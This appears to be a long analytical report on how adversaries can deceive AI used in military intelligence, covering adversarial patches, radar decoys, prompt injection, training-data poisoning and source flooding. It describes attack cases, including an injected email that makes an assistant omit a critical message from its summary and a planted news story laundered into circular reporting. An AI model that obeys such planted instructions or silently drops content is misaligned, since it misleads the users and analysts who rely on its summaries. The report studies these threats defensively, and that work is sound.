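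Controls also matter in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026), which tested patches against a YOLOv3 detector trained on overhead images of cars. Optimised patches reduced the detector's average precision, a score that reflects both misses and false alarms, from 56% to between 4% and 11%. Random patches reduced it to between 20% and 40%, so part of the drop did not depend on optimisation. For patches on the roof, a random pattern produced more than two-thirds of the loss. The attack still worked in simulated rain, fog, snow and other conditions, where average precision fell from 34% to between 6% and 14%.

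The physical results in Woo and Lee's paper come from *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The researchers put poster-sized patterns on or around real cars and filmed them from heights of about 40 and 60 metres, in sun and shade, with some cars moving. The detector's average confidence fell to between 20% and 75% of its earlier level, depending on the car and the conditions. A drop in confidence does not always hide a car. If the detection cut-off is 0.3, a car whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.45 is still detected.

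Detectors can fail badly when the attacker controls the picture, but attacks work less well when one pattern has to work from many angles and heights. None of these tests used satellite images of a full-sized altered aircraft, which is the case that matters most for intelligence.

### Radar and radio

Many satellites now use synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radio echoes and works at night and through cloud. An opponent can change such an image with corner reflectors, metal shapes that send a strong echo back to the radar. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated placing four reflectors on and near a target, which fooled a recognition model 69% of the time. The simulated attacker had full access to the model but did not know the radar's viewing angle, which made the test more realistic than earlier ones. Lemeire and colleagues stated that nobody had yet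 physically demonstrated such an attack on imaging radar.

An adversary might also use jamming. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, designed an attack to match what electronic jamming can do to a radar signal, but they claim only that it could potentially be used physically.

Radar deserves attention even though this evidence is thin. Lemeire and colleagues note that people find radar images harder to read than photographs, so users probably rely more on software, and the attacker has less need to make the change subtle.

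A false signal can be as simple as a fake radio call. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes one that Maurin made near Pokrovsk, Ukraine, in January 2025. Knowing that Russian forces were listening, Maurin pretended to be in a trench whose status was unknown and called for help. Two minutes later, in view of a Ukrainian drone, two soldiers and an apparent prisoner came out of a bunker to check the trench. The call misled people, but software that transcribes and sorts intercepted radio traffic would receive the same false words.

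### Field evidence from Ukraine and Iran

In the best-known field case, Russia put tyres on its bombers. Schuyler Moore of US Central Command said they were meant to confuse image-matching missile seekers. TWZ's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* explains that Russia might have worried about such seekers because Ukraine had modified its Neptune missiles to strike targets on land, and image matching would make them largely immune to electronic jamming. The article also suggested that the tyres might break up the aircraft's infrared signature.

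Guo and colleagues found that all three of their detectors were most sensitive around the wings and the front and centre of the fuselage. Russian crews laid tyres in roughly the same places, so they may have covered some of the right areas without any optimisation. The overlap could be a coincidence, since those are also the places where a tyre will stay put. There is no public measurement of how often the tyres worked, and they did not stop the Ukrainian drone strikes of June 2025.

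In June 2026, Russian trucks began appearing with black-and-white stripes and swirling patterns. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) links the paint to Ukraine's growing use of medium-range drones against supply routes. Todd Humphreys, quoted in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), said the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the images used to train the drone's model. He expected any particular paint job to work only briefly, because developers could retrain the model on thousands of images of painted trucks.

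Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* reports that AI experts expect the same. Retraining does not end the contest, though, because the enemy can switch to another object once the model has learned to recognise the first, as Xataka On pointed out about tyres. A can of paint also costs the enemy less than thousands of labelled images cost the defender.

Russian forces have also tried fabrication. *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) describes mannequins in trenches that an AI system could mistake for soldiers. In December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* reported that Ukrainian drone operators had found dummy weapons in plain view near real ones that were much better hidden. Those dummies were meant to fool human operators, but they would work just as well against a detection model. If the model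 finds the obvious launcher, its users may accept that plausible result and stop looking.

The best evidence that decoys are affecting intelligence concerns radar satellites. In September 2026, Intelligence Online's *Le renseignement militaire ukrainien sollicite Iceye face aux nouveaux leurres radar russes* reported that Ukraine's military intelligence service was seeing more false positives in radar images of high-value targets. The service blamed a new generation of Russian decoys and approached Iceye, the Finnish company that supplies the images, to discuss other ways of taking them. It is not known whether the decoys misled detection software, the analysts or both.

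Decoys have a clearer record against air defences. Russia launches unarmed drones, called Gerbera and Parodiya, alongside its armed ones. Each carries a lens that reflects radar strongly enough to make the drone resemble an armed Shahed. According to Maurin, these decoys cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Maurin runs a company that develops decoys and so has an interest in their success, but describes their effect on automated classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result".

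Evidence from Iran is thinner. *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) describes wreckage found there, which shows that American forces have used the ADM-160, an air-launched decoy that imitates an aircraft. The wreckage does not show whether the decoy fooled Iranian software or operators. Wolman (2026), writing for the Israeli news site Ynet, describes dummy targets and AI-manipulated satellite images in the war between Israel, the United States and Iran. The article is good evidence of attempts to deceive, but it does not show how automated detection performed.

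### What full automation adds

Armies used dummy tanks long before computer vision, but deception may be harder to catch when no person checks a model's output. The philosopher David Danks argued in IEEE Spectrum that the precise changes that fool a model are unlikely to occur by accident in everyday life, but that a military opponent has the time and ability to create them and often controls the ground the sensors are watching. Danks thought that a person in or on the loop could often notice such an attack. But much surveillance data is too voluminous for people to monitor, so the model's error may reach decision-makers unchecked.

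Danks also warned about processing on the sensor itself. If a satellite's software sends down only the anomalies it finds, it may not keep the original image, so an analyst who later became suspicious might have no photograph to examine. This is a serious problem for plans to run recognition software on spacecraft. A satellite operator could reduce it by storing at least a sample of the images that the software rejects.

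Automation also lets an opponent test a deception in advance. A deception planner can only guess how a foreign analyst will react to a painted aircraft, but can run a detector on it thousands of times. Good images for this are public. Hartnett and colleagues used xView, a collection of satellite images that NGA helped to assemble, with 60 classes of labelled objects, including cargo planes. An opponent could train a substitute detector on those images, design a pattern that fools it, and hope that the pattern transfers, meaning that it also fools the real model.

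*ARMOR* (2026), a study of car detection from above, distinguishes "transfer" attackers, who know nothing about the defences, from "defence-aware" attackers, who design patches directly against them. If an agency keeps its model secret, most opponents are limited to transfer attacks, unless they steal the model or can obtain the same commercial product.

Attacks transfer unpredictably between models. Shrestha and colleagues designed their decals using SegFormer-B0 and one detector, then tried them on other models. The printable version succeeded about 78% of the time against DeepLabv3, a different segmentation model, but only about 2% of the time against SegFormer-B2, a larger model from the same family as SegFormer-B0. An opponent who had tested an attack on one model could therefore badly misjudge how well it would work on another. The sensitive regions that Guo and colleagues found in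 all three detectors are more worrying, because they might help an opponent decide where to place a pattern without knowing the exact model.

The opponent also gets little feedback. An air force can see whether a missile hit its bomber, but it cannot normally see how many of its aircraft an enemy has counted. Guo and colleagues' search program depended on checking the detector's output after each change, which an opponent could not do with a secret intelligence system. The opponent could still test changes on a substitute detector, and could try several tricks at once in the hope that one would work.

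If an agency runs the same model over every airfield, a pattern that fools the model at one airfield can work at others, so the opponent has a reason to use it on every aircraft. But the angle, light and resolution differ between sites and between passes. If a pattern hides a bomber on 40% of passes, and each pass is independent, the chance that it hides the bomber on five passes in a row is about 1%. An aircraft that repeatedly vanishes and reappears should arouse suspicion, as long as the software compares passes. If every satellite passes at a similar hour and angle, the results will not be independent and the pattern could hide the bomber for much longer.

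### Are ordinary methods a bigger threat?

The main practical objection to such attacks comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined attacks that hide objects from military AI. They found many of them infeasible to design and deploy because they require too much knowledge of the target model and impractical delivery methods. Established techniques that do not rely on adversarial patterns could be a better choice.

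In a field test, Hartnett's team, most of whom worked at RAND, put printed patches in a Californian desert and had a drone film a Jeep driving around, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They ran four versions of the object detector Faster R-CNN on 22 video sequences and concluded that the physical attacks were "entirely ineffective". The test used one vehicle, none of the models was state of the art, and the researchers judged some results by eye. They acknowledged that they had not explored the possible conditions systematically. Still, a real patch would also have to work despite dust, glare and trees.

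Later work has weakened one part of the objection, because Guo and colleagues' attack needs no knowledge of a model's internals, and anyone can make squares of coloured paper. But RAND's view that physical attacks are difficult has held up well. Shrestha and colleagues' decals barely affected detectors even in simulation, and attacks on radar images remain almost entirely simulated. Du and colleagues' cars are the main counterexample, but they were much closer to the camera than an airfield is to a satellite.

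*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) adds that attackers who already have access to a system will often find it more practical to attack the AI's software, data or hardware by conventional means than to calculate an adversarial input. This fits Hartnett and colleagues' point about intruders, but conventional attacks do not help an opponent who cannot enter the network and can only rearrange aircraft on the ground.

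The RAND argument is therefore a good reason not to expect carefully computed patterns on enemy bombers, but it is weaker evidence that automated detection is safe. Tyres, stripes and reflectors require no access to a model and little mathematics, yet they may make an object look different enough from the training images to cause an error. The RAND study also dealt with hiding objects, while the most suggestive field report, the rise in false positives in Ukraine's radar images, concerns faking them.

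Comparing readings from different sensors is probably a better defence than trying to anticipate every pattern. A silhouette painted on tarmac may look like a fighter in a photograph, but it has no upright tail to reflect radar. Tyres change how a bomber looks, but it is still a very large metal object. In RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), an expert said that the paint's effect would depend partly on how drones combine ordinary cameras with thermal ones. An opponent can build decoys that fool several sensors, but each extra sensor they have to fool makes them more expensive.

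This defence depends on the order of steps in the pipeline. If a model that reads only photographs selects sites for closer study and misses an aircraft, analysts may never request the radar image that would have revealed it.

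## How can planted text mislead models that read and write reports?

Language models that summarise foreign news or draft assessments work on text that an opponent may have written. Planting a web page is cheaper than painting an airfield, and an opponent can do it from anywhere. Planted text can mislead a model by three routes:

- In prompt injection, a collected document carries text that the model treats as an instruction. A news page might contain a hidden line telling AI systems to leave bombers out of any summary.
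- In poisoning, corrupted training data can make a model give wrong answers even when every document in front of it is genuine.
- In source flooding, an opponent repeats a false claim on many pages, which makes it look well supported. The model works as designed and accurately summarises what the pages claim.

Each route needs a different defence. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in documents, but this does little against flooding, because a model that accurately summarises fifty false pages has made no technical error. Checking documents, however carefully, cannot remove a fault that the model acquired in training.

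### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the document it is working on as one stream of text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) explains that many applications cannot reliably separate the two, so the model can follow a sentence in the document as if the developer had written it.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which a user asks an AI assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains an instruction to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack worked, the user received an ordinary-looking summary of the other messages. An analyst who read only a model's summary of an intercepted inbox would likewise have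 no reason to suspect that a message was missing.

The 464 competitors made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Competitors could see the conversation that led up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A foreign intelligence service would rarely know as much about an agency's pipeline, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

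Newer models resist planted text much better. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* puts the same figure at 2.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5 and reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Weaker models remain exposed. An average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded in *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark that included the much older GPT-4o-mini among its test models.

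These results are encouraging, but Gray Swan's benchmark mainly tests whether hidden text can trigger a harmful action, such as stealing data or making an unauthorised payment. A slanted summary may be harder to prevent, because the user asked for a summary and a missing sentence looks like ordinary editing. The benchmark also reuses attacks from past competitions. Dziemian and colleagues point to earlier research in which a defence stopped every attack in testing, but attackers who then adapted to it beat it easily.

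Khodayari and colleagues measured how planted instructions affect summaries. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected servers, and confirmed about 15,400 injected instructions. They then asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing 100 of these instructions, giving each model every page in four formats. The models followed the hidden instruction in 3.9% of trials when they received plain text, and in 1.1% when they received the page's original code. The code contains clues that a passage is invisible to human readers, and converting the page to plain text removes them. Some of the apparent resistance occurred because long pages of code often exceeded what a model could process.

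On plain text, small models followed the instruction 8% of the time, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups, including the leading companies' closed models. An intelligence pipeline that strips pages down to text before translating them might therefore make injection easier. An agency that runs a small model on an isolated network, for secrecy or cost, might also face a higher risk.

Even a low success rate can be enough for an opponent who plants many documents. If each of 50 documents had an independent 2.5% chance of working, at least one would work about 72% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that ignores one hidden instruction will probably ignore a near copy. The opponent would therefore have to vary the instructions.

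Many of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were site owners' attempts to protect their content or detect AI visitors, and about a tenth tried to manipulate reputations. Most had nothing to do with espionage, but 87% were invisible to people, so an analyst who opens the page in a browser to check a summary will usually see nothing wrong. According to *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), websites can also recognise the software that fetches pages for research agents, and can serve the planted text only to the agent and a clean page to anyone who follows the citation. To catch either trick, the analyst needs a saved copy of exactly what the model received.

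### Poisoning

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known recent experiment on poisoning, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The researchers tested whether the finished models would produce gibberish after the phrase but write normally otherwise.

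The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models did not need more than 250, even though they learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

The result shows that an opponent can plant a simple behaviour without controlling a fixed share of the internet, but not that 250 documents can make a model assert that an airfield is empty. Gibberish is also about the easiest fault for an analyst to notice, although in a fully automated pipeline it could block reporting on any subject whose documents contained the phrase. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and in a related experiment further training on clean text gradually weakened it.

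Changing what a model states as fact seems to be harder. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports training an 8-billion-parameter model on documents that supported 40 false facts. The model accepted the facts 8% of the time with one document per fact and 28% with 100, but only 32% with 500.

An opponent must also get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely this is for comments posted under web pages. They detected comments on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments they inserted in simulation, and 5.5% of those then survived quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance per page, so an opponent who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final data would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible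 with automated posting.

The effect on a finished assistant was weaker. Graf and colleagues used poisoned text to make models favour one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. After the models were trained to follow instructions, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the larger ones. All had at most 1.3 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues in the far larger models that agencies use.

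*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) reports the most relevant test for intelligence. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts falsely said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Although 183 people had faced legal action, only 24 had been charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. A model trained on the false posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. When asked for a public briefing, it included the claim in seven of nine answers. It often repeated the story of mass arrests without the figure of 183, so a search for that number would have missed those answers. However, the posts made up 1.76% of the training text, which is a large share.

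Tian and Rizoiu also found that direct questions are a poor test for poisoning. They trained models on false capitals, then applied a fixed rule to the models' yes-or-no answers to choose a capital from eight cards. In one small model, 18 choices switched from the true capital to the false one, but the model still answered correctly in 12 of those cases when asked directly. An agency could ask a model where a bomber regiment is based, get the right answer, and still receive assessments that lean towards the wrong base.

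### Source flooding and gaps in coverage

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published a study of the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard concluded that the network aimed to affect AI models' answers rather than to reach human readers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). Leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions.

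The common name for this tactic, "LLM grooming", covers two of the routes, poisoning (the sites' text enters training data) and source flooding (a chatbot finds the sites through a search engine while answering a question). NewsGuard's 33% figure does not distinguish between them.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in a Harvard journal, disputed the figure and the explanation. In April 2025, its researchers put 13 questions based on Russian disinformation to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Four answers, about 1%, used a Pravda link to support disinformation. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones and for counting some answers that flagged the claim as disinformation.

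Nearly all the citations of Pravda sites came in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream news had not covered, such as particular claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The researchers blamed "data voids", topics on which reliable information is scarce, so a search returns whatever exists. They thought this explained the citations better than successful manipulation did, but acknowledged that their study was small and preliminary.

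The reply is convincing about ordinary users, who rarely ask such questions, but less reassuring for intelligence agencies, whose analysts routinely ask about obscure units, minor officials and remote bases. An opponent can also seek out gaps in coverage. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, notes earlier findings that hostile states may be targeting data voids to influence chatbots. A gap in coverage and deliberate manipulation can therefore both contribute to the same false answer. Lawfare describes how they combine when a story spreads through many fringe outlets until AI systems that summarise the web repeat it.

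Where few sources cover a topic, an opponent may need to plant very little text. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that search the web repeatedly and write reports with citations. Across many differently worded questions on the same topic, the agents kept returning to the same few pages that anyone can edit, such as Reddit threads. The researchers simulated adding as few as 13 words to the search-result text for one such page. When a search returned the altered text, 38% to 51% of the resulting reports mentioned what it promoted. The added words were a plain false recommendation, with no instruction to the model.

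Zhang and colleagues tested three open research systems and could not run the attack on commercial ones without altering the live web. Their filters did not reliably detect the planted text. Excluding all user-written pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse. An intelligence agency would lose even more by excluding these pages, since a resident's post about fuel trucks may be the first public sign that a squadron is preparing to move.

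### One false document in an automated pipeline

Suppose an opponent wants an agency with a fully automated pipeline to think that a bomber squadron has left its airfield, when the aircraft are under shelters. The opponent places a false story on a little-known local news site, quoting one unnamed resident who claims to have watched the bombers leave for a base in the east.

The story first has to be selected by triage software, which passes it on because it finds almost no other news of the squadron. The obscure subject and single source make the claim hard to verify, and they also mean the software has few other stories to choose from.

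Next, a language model writes a daily summary, which reads, "Local media report that the squadron has moved east." The sentence is accurate, but it no longer mentions the unnamed resident. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' tests, one planted comment about a fictitious restaurant in Austin, Texas, became the statement that the restaurant was "highly recommended".

A second model then drafts a weekly assessment of bomber readiness from the daily summaries. It writes that the squadron has moved east and cites the agency's own summary. The reference to the local site is now gone too, so the claim appears to come from a much better source.

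Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, observed this kind of drift within a single research agent. They planted five documents with fabricated chains of reasoning among the pages the agent could retrieve. As the agent built later stages of its report on earlier ones, the planted content went from shaping how the subject was framed to being treated as established fact. Tying every follow-up question to the user's original one cut their contamination score from 38.5% to 18.3% in a test of ten questions. This limits how far planted text can steer the research, but would not help when the false claim directly answers the original question, as it does here.

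Finally, software that rates the claim's credibility finds both the weekly assessment and the original news story, and counts them as two sources that agree. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting. Alevizos and Dekker (2024), in *Towards an AI-Enhanced Cyber Threat Intelligence Processing Pipeline*, propose that software raise the credibility score of a computer-security threat when two independent sources report it. This rule is sensible if the sources really are independent, but it could reward circular reporting if the software mistakes a copy for a second source. They also suggest mapping the relationships between sources, which could expose the copying, but only if each product records where its claims came from.

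Probability theory shows how much damage the double count does. For a claim $H$ and two reports $E_1$ and $E_2$ that are independent once the truth of $H$ is fixed:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E_1,E_2)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E_1,E_2)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E_1 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_2 \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The left side is the odds that the claim is true after both reports. The first term on the right is the odds beforehand, and each of the others is how much more likely a report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Say the agency initially gives the move a 20% chance, and a report like this is four times as likely if the squadron has moved as if it hasn't. One report raises the probability to 50%. A second independent report would raise it to 80%, and a third to 94%. But the weekly assessment only repeats the news story,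 so its term should be 1 and the probability should stay at 50%. Software that misses the connection would count the assessment as independent and raise the probability to 80% without any new evidence.

An analyst could have stopped the error at any of these steps, but would have needed to see something different each time.

| Step | What the analyst would need to see | Evidence that the step can fail |
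|---|---|---|
| Selection | The story itself, the site's history and the lack of other coverage | Experiments on research agents; chatbots citing Pravda sites in the open |
| Daily summary | The text the model received, next to its summary | Experiments on research agents and web pages |
| Weekly assessment | The original story behind the cited summary | Experiments within one agent; inferred for separate agency products |
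| Counting sources | The origin of both sources, traced back to the same resident | Inferred from published designs |

The daily summary is probably the best place to stop the error. People cannot read every document at the selection stage, but an analyst checking the summary only has to compare one short claim with one short story, in which the unnamed resident is still easy to find. An analyst who saw only the finished weekly assessment would find a fluent sentence that cites the agency's own work. Approving it would satisfy the definition of a human in the loop but do little to expose the error. A recent satellite or radar image of the shelters might do more, because its content does not depend on anything the opponent published.

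Parts of this chain have occurred in public. Thousands of web pages already contain hidden instructions, and Zhang and colleagues report that several online communities said they had been targeted with content meant to manipulate AI answers. But there is no public case of a planted document passing through an intelligence agency's automated products and then seeming to be confirmed by them. That absence is weak evidence of safety because, as Lievisse Adriaanse notes, agencies classify much of the relevant data.

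The false claim could also outlast its discovery. NGA has begun training commercial models on its own past reporting, so an error in a finished assessment could become training data, and flooding would then lead to poisoning. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered most at this later stage of training too, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Correcting the record may not be enough. When Tian and Rizoiu retrained their models on the true capitals, the models answered direct questions correctly again, but the choices that depended on those answers did not fully recover. An agency that discovered the false story would therefore have to trace and correct every product that used it, then test any model trained on those products for errors in its judgements as well as in its answers about the squadron.

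## What do analysts catch that automated checks miss?

Analysts protect a pipeline against deception by noticing manipulation that the models miss. The tyre-covered Tu-95 at Engels-2 is an encouraging example, because it still looks like a bomber to a person. Experiments generally support the idea that people and models make different mistakes, but the difference shrinks when people have to hurry or when the model is hard to fool. Most of the evidence comes from volunteers looking at animals and household objects, not from analysts looking at airfields.

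### Why models accept images that people reject

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how wide a range of images a network will classify as the same thing. They started with random noise and adjusted its pixels until the network classified it as, say, a cat with more than 90% confidence. The result still looked like noise to a person. They made many such images and estimated how many independent directions they varied in. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image contains 3,072 numbers, so such images can vary in at most 3,072 directions. The images that an ordinary network assigned to one class varied in about 3,060 directions, while real photographs of that class varied in about 10.

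Almost any picture is therefore close to one that the network would classify as a cat, which helps explain why small changes can fool it. Among 18 networks, those that accepted a narrower range of images were also harder to fool, as this explanation predicts. But even the most robust networks accepted vastly more images than people would. An opponent can therefore choose from an enormous number of patterns that fool a model and mean nothing to an analyst.

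### Can people predict a machine's mistakes?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can work out how a machine will misread a picture. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 online volunteers, using images that had fooled well-known networks. In the first, 200 people saw 48 abstract patterns, each of which a network had confidently labelled as a familiar object. For example, the network labelled a round golden blob "bagel". Volunteers chose between the network's label and a random one from the same set, and picked the network's label 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

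Another experiment came closer to physical deception. It used computer-generated objects with misleading surface textures, such as an orange that a network took for a power drill from several angles. Volunteers picked the network's label about 60% of the time, again against 50% for guessing, according to a reanalysis by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

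The reanalysis also cast doubt on one of the study's most striking results, that 88% of volunteers agreed with the network more often than chance when choosing from all 48 labels. A person could beat chance by agreeing with the network on only two of the 48 images. The average volunteer agreed on about 10% of them, compared with 2% for guessing.

Dujmović and colleagues then made the wrong answers more plausible. For example, a network labelled a pattern containing a glowing orange curve as a volcano, and the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People picked the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random, but 28.5% of the time when they were plausible, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four labels.

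The harder test is probably the better guide to intelligence work, because an analyst often has to choose between aircraft that look alike. Analysts may therefore be poor at predicting which fighter a detector will mistake a painted shape for, but they don't need to predict this to reject the shape as paint. A more serious limitation is that nearly all of the volunteers knew the pictures had produced surprising answers, whereas a reviewer first has to notice that something is wrong.

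Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could decipher changes too small to see, but pointed out that slightly rotating or resizing an image usually defeats such changes. An opponent who can only alter the scene in front of a camera will therefore usually need a visible pattern that an analyst could find. An intruder who can edit the image file does not need a visible pattern.

### Does time to look help?

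People are easier to fool when they see an image only briefly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered pictures to fool ten image-recognition networks, each fitted with a filter that imitated the blurring of the human eye. They showed 38 people altered and unaltered pictures for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by flashing patterns that interrupted further processing, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

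People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals or on pictures with the same alteration added upside down, so the extra noise alone did not explain the effect. In some trials neither label was right, for instance when an altered picture of another object appeared with the choices "cat" and "dog". People then leaned towards the label the alteration was designed to produce.

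The alterations generally did not fool people who had unlimited time to look. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports some exceptions. In a cat-or-dog test without a time limit, people chose wrongly 13.5% of the time on altered pictures and 8.9% on control pictures. These alterations were fairly large, and the researchers thought they might simply have covered useful parts of the animals.

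Their main experiments used much smaller changes. Nearly 400 people in each experiment compared two almost identical versions of a picture, with no time limit, and chose the one that looked more like a cat or some other target. One experiment deliberately used pictures unrelated to the target, such as an omelette. When no pixel value changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, people made the choice favoured by the alteration in 52% of cases. A network that had not been used to design the alterations did so in 85.3% of cases.

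A bias of two choices in a hundred shows that people are not immune, but it matters little to an analyst with a clear picture of a bomber. It could matter slightly more when the picture is blurred and the analyst cannot decide between two types of fighter. Even then, an agency would gain far more by giving analysts enough time. An analyst who spends ten seconds on a detection looks for about 160 times as long as Elsayed's volunteers did.

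People who can recognise an object may still fail to notice that its image has been altered. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people photographs of birds and asked whether each had been altered. The volunteers had seen examples beforehand. They spotted more than 80% of the largest changes, which moved pixel values by up to 8 out of 255, but almost always missed the smallest, which moved them by no more than 1. The smallest changes still cut the accuracy of two undefended networks from about 75% to less than 1%.

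The study did not ask volunteers to identify the birds, but a change they could not detect is unlikely to have misled many of them. An analyst in the same position would probably identify the aircraft correctly without knowing why the detector had missed it. Reviewers should therefore look for aircraft before they look for signs of tampering. To find aircraft that have been hidden from the model, they need to open images in which it found nothing.

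The human advantage is smaller against images designed to fool a robust model. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best model and showed the successful images to a small group of people. They estimated that about one altered image in ten no longer matched its original label, even to a human observer. Extra time did not always help. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an altered picture of a house that both a model and most observers took for a road.

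These pictures were only 32 pixels across in Bartoldson's study. A truck in a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels spans no more pixels than that, so the result may apply better to small vehicles than to bombers. As models become harder to fool, the attacks that still work may increasingly fool analysts too, which would make human review less useful as an independent check.

### How strong are the automated defences?

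The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which puts altered images into the training data with their correct labels. Its usual formula adds one step to the attacker's formula for finding a harmful change:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attacker's search for the worst cases, which can change each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$. The outer part adjusts the model's internal numbers, $\theta$, to reduce the average loss on those cases. Training repeats both steps many times.

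*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models trained this way with ordinary ones. The table gives accuracy for the most robust model on three standard collections of photographs. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255 on the two CIFAR collections and by up to 4 out of 255 on ImageNet.

| Collection | Most robust model, unaltered images | Same model, under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
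|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

This is a large improvement on an undefended model, whose accuracy under such attacks can fall to zero. But the defence also makes models less accurate on unaltered images, by an average of 8.5 percentage points on ImageNet compared with ordinary models of the same design. An agency that adopted it might misread fewer disguised airfields but more undisguised ones. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2024, so better ones may exist, but the tests permit only slight changes to images, far smaller than those that tyres or paint make.

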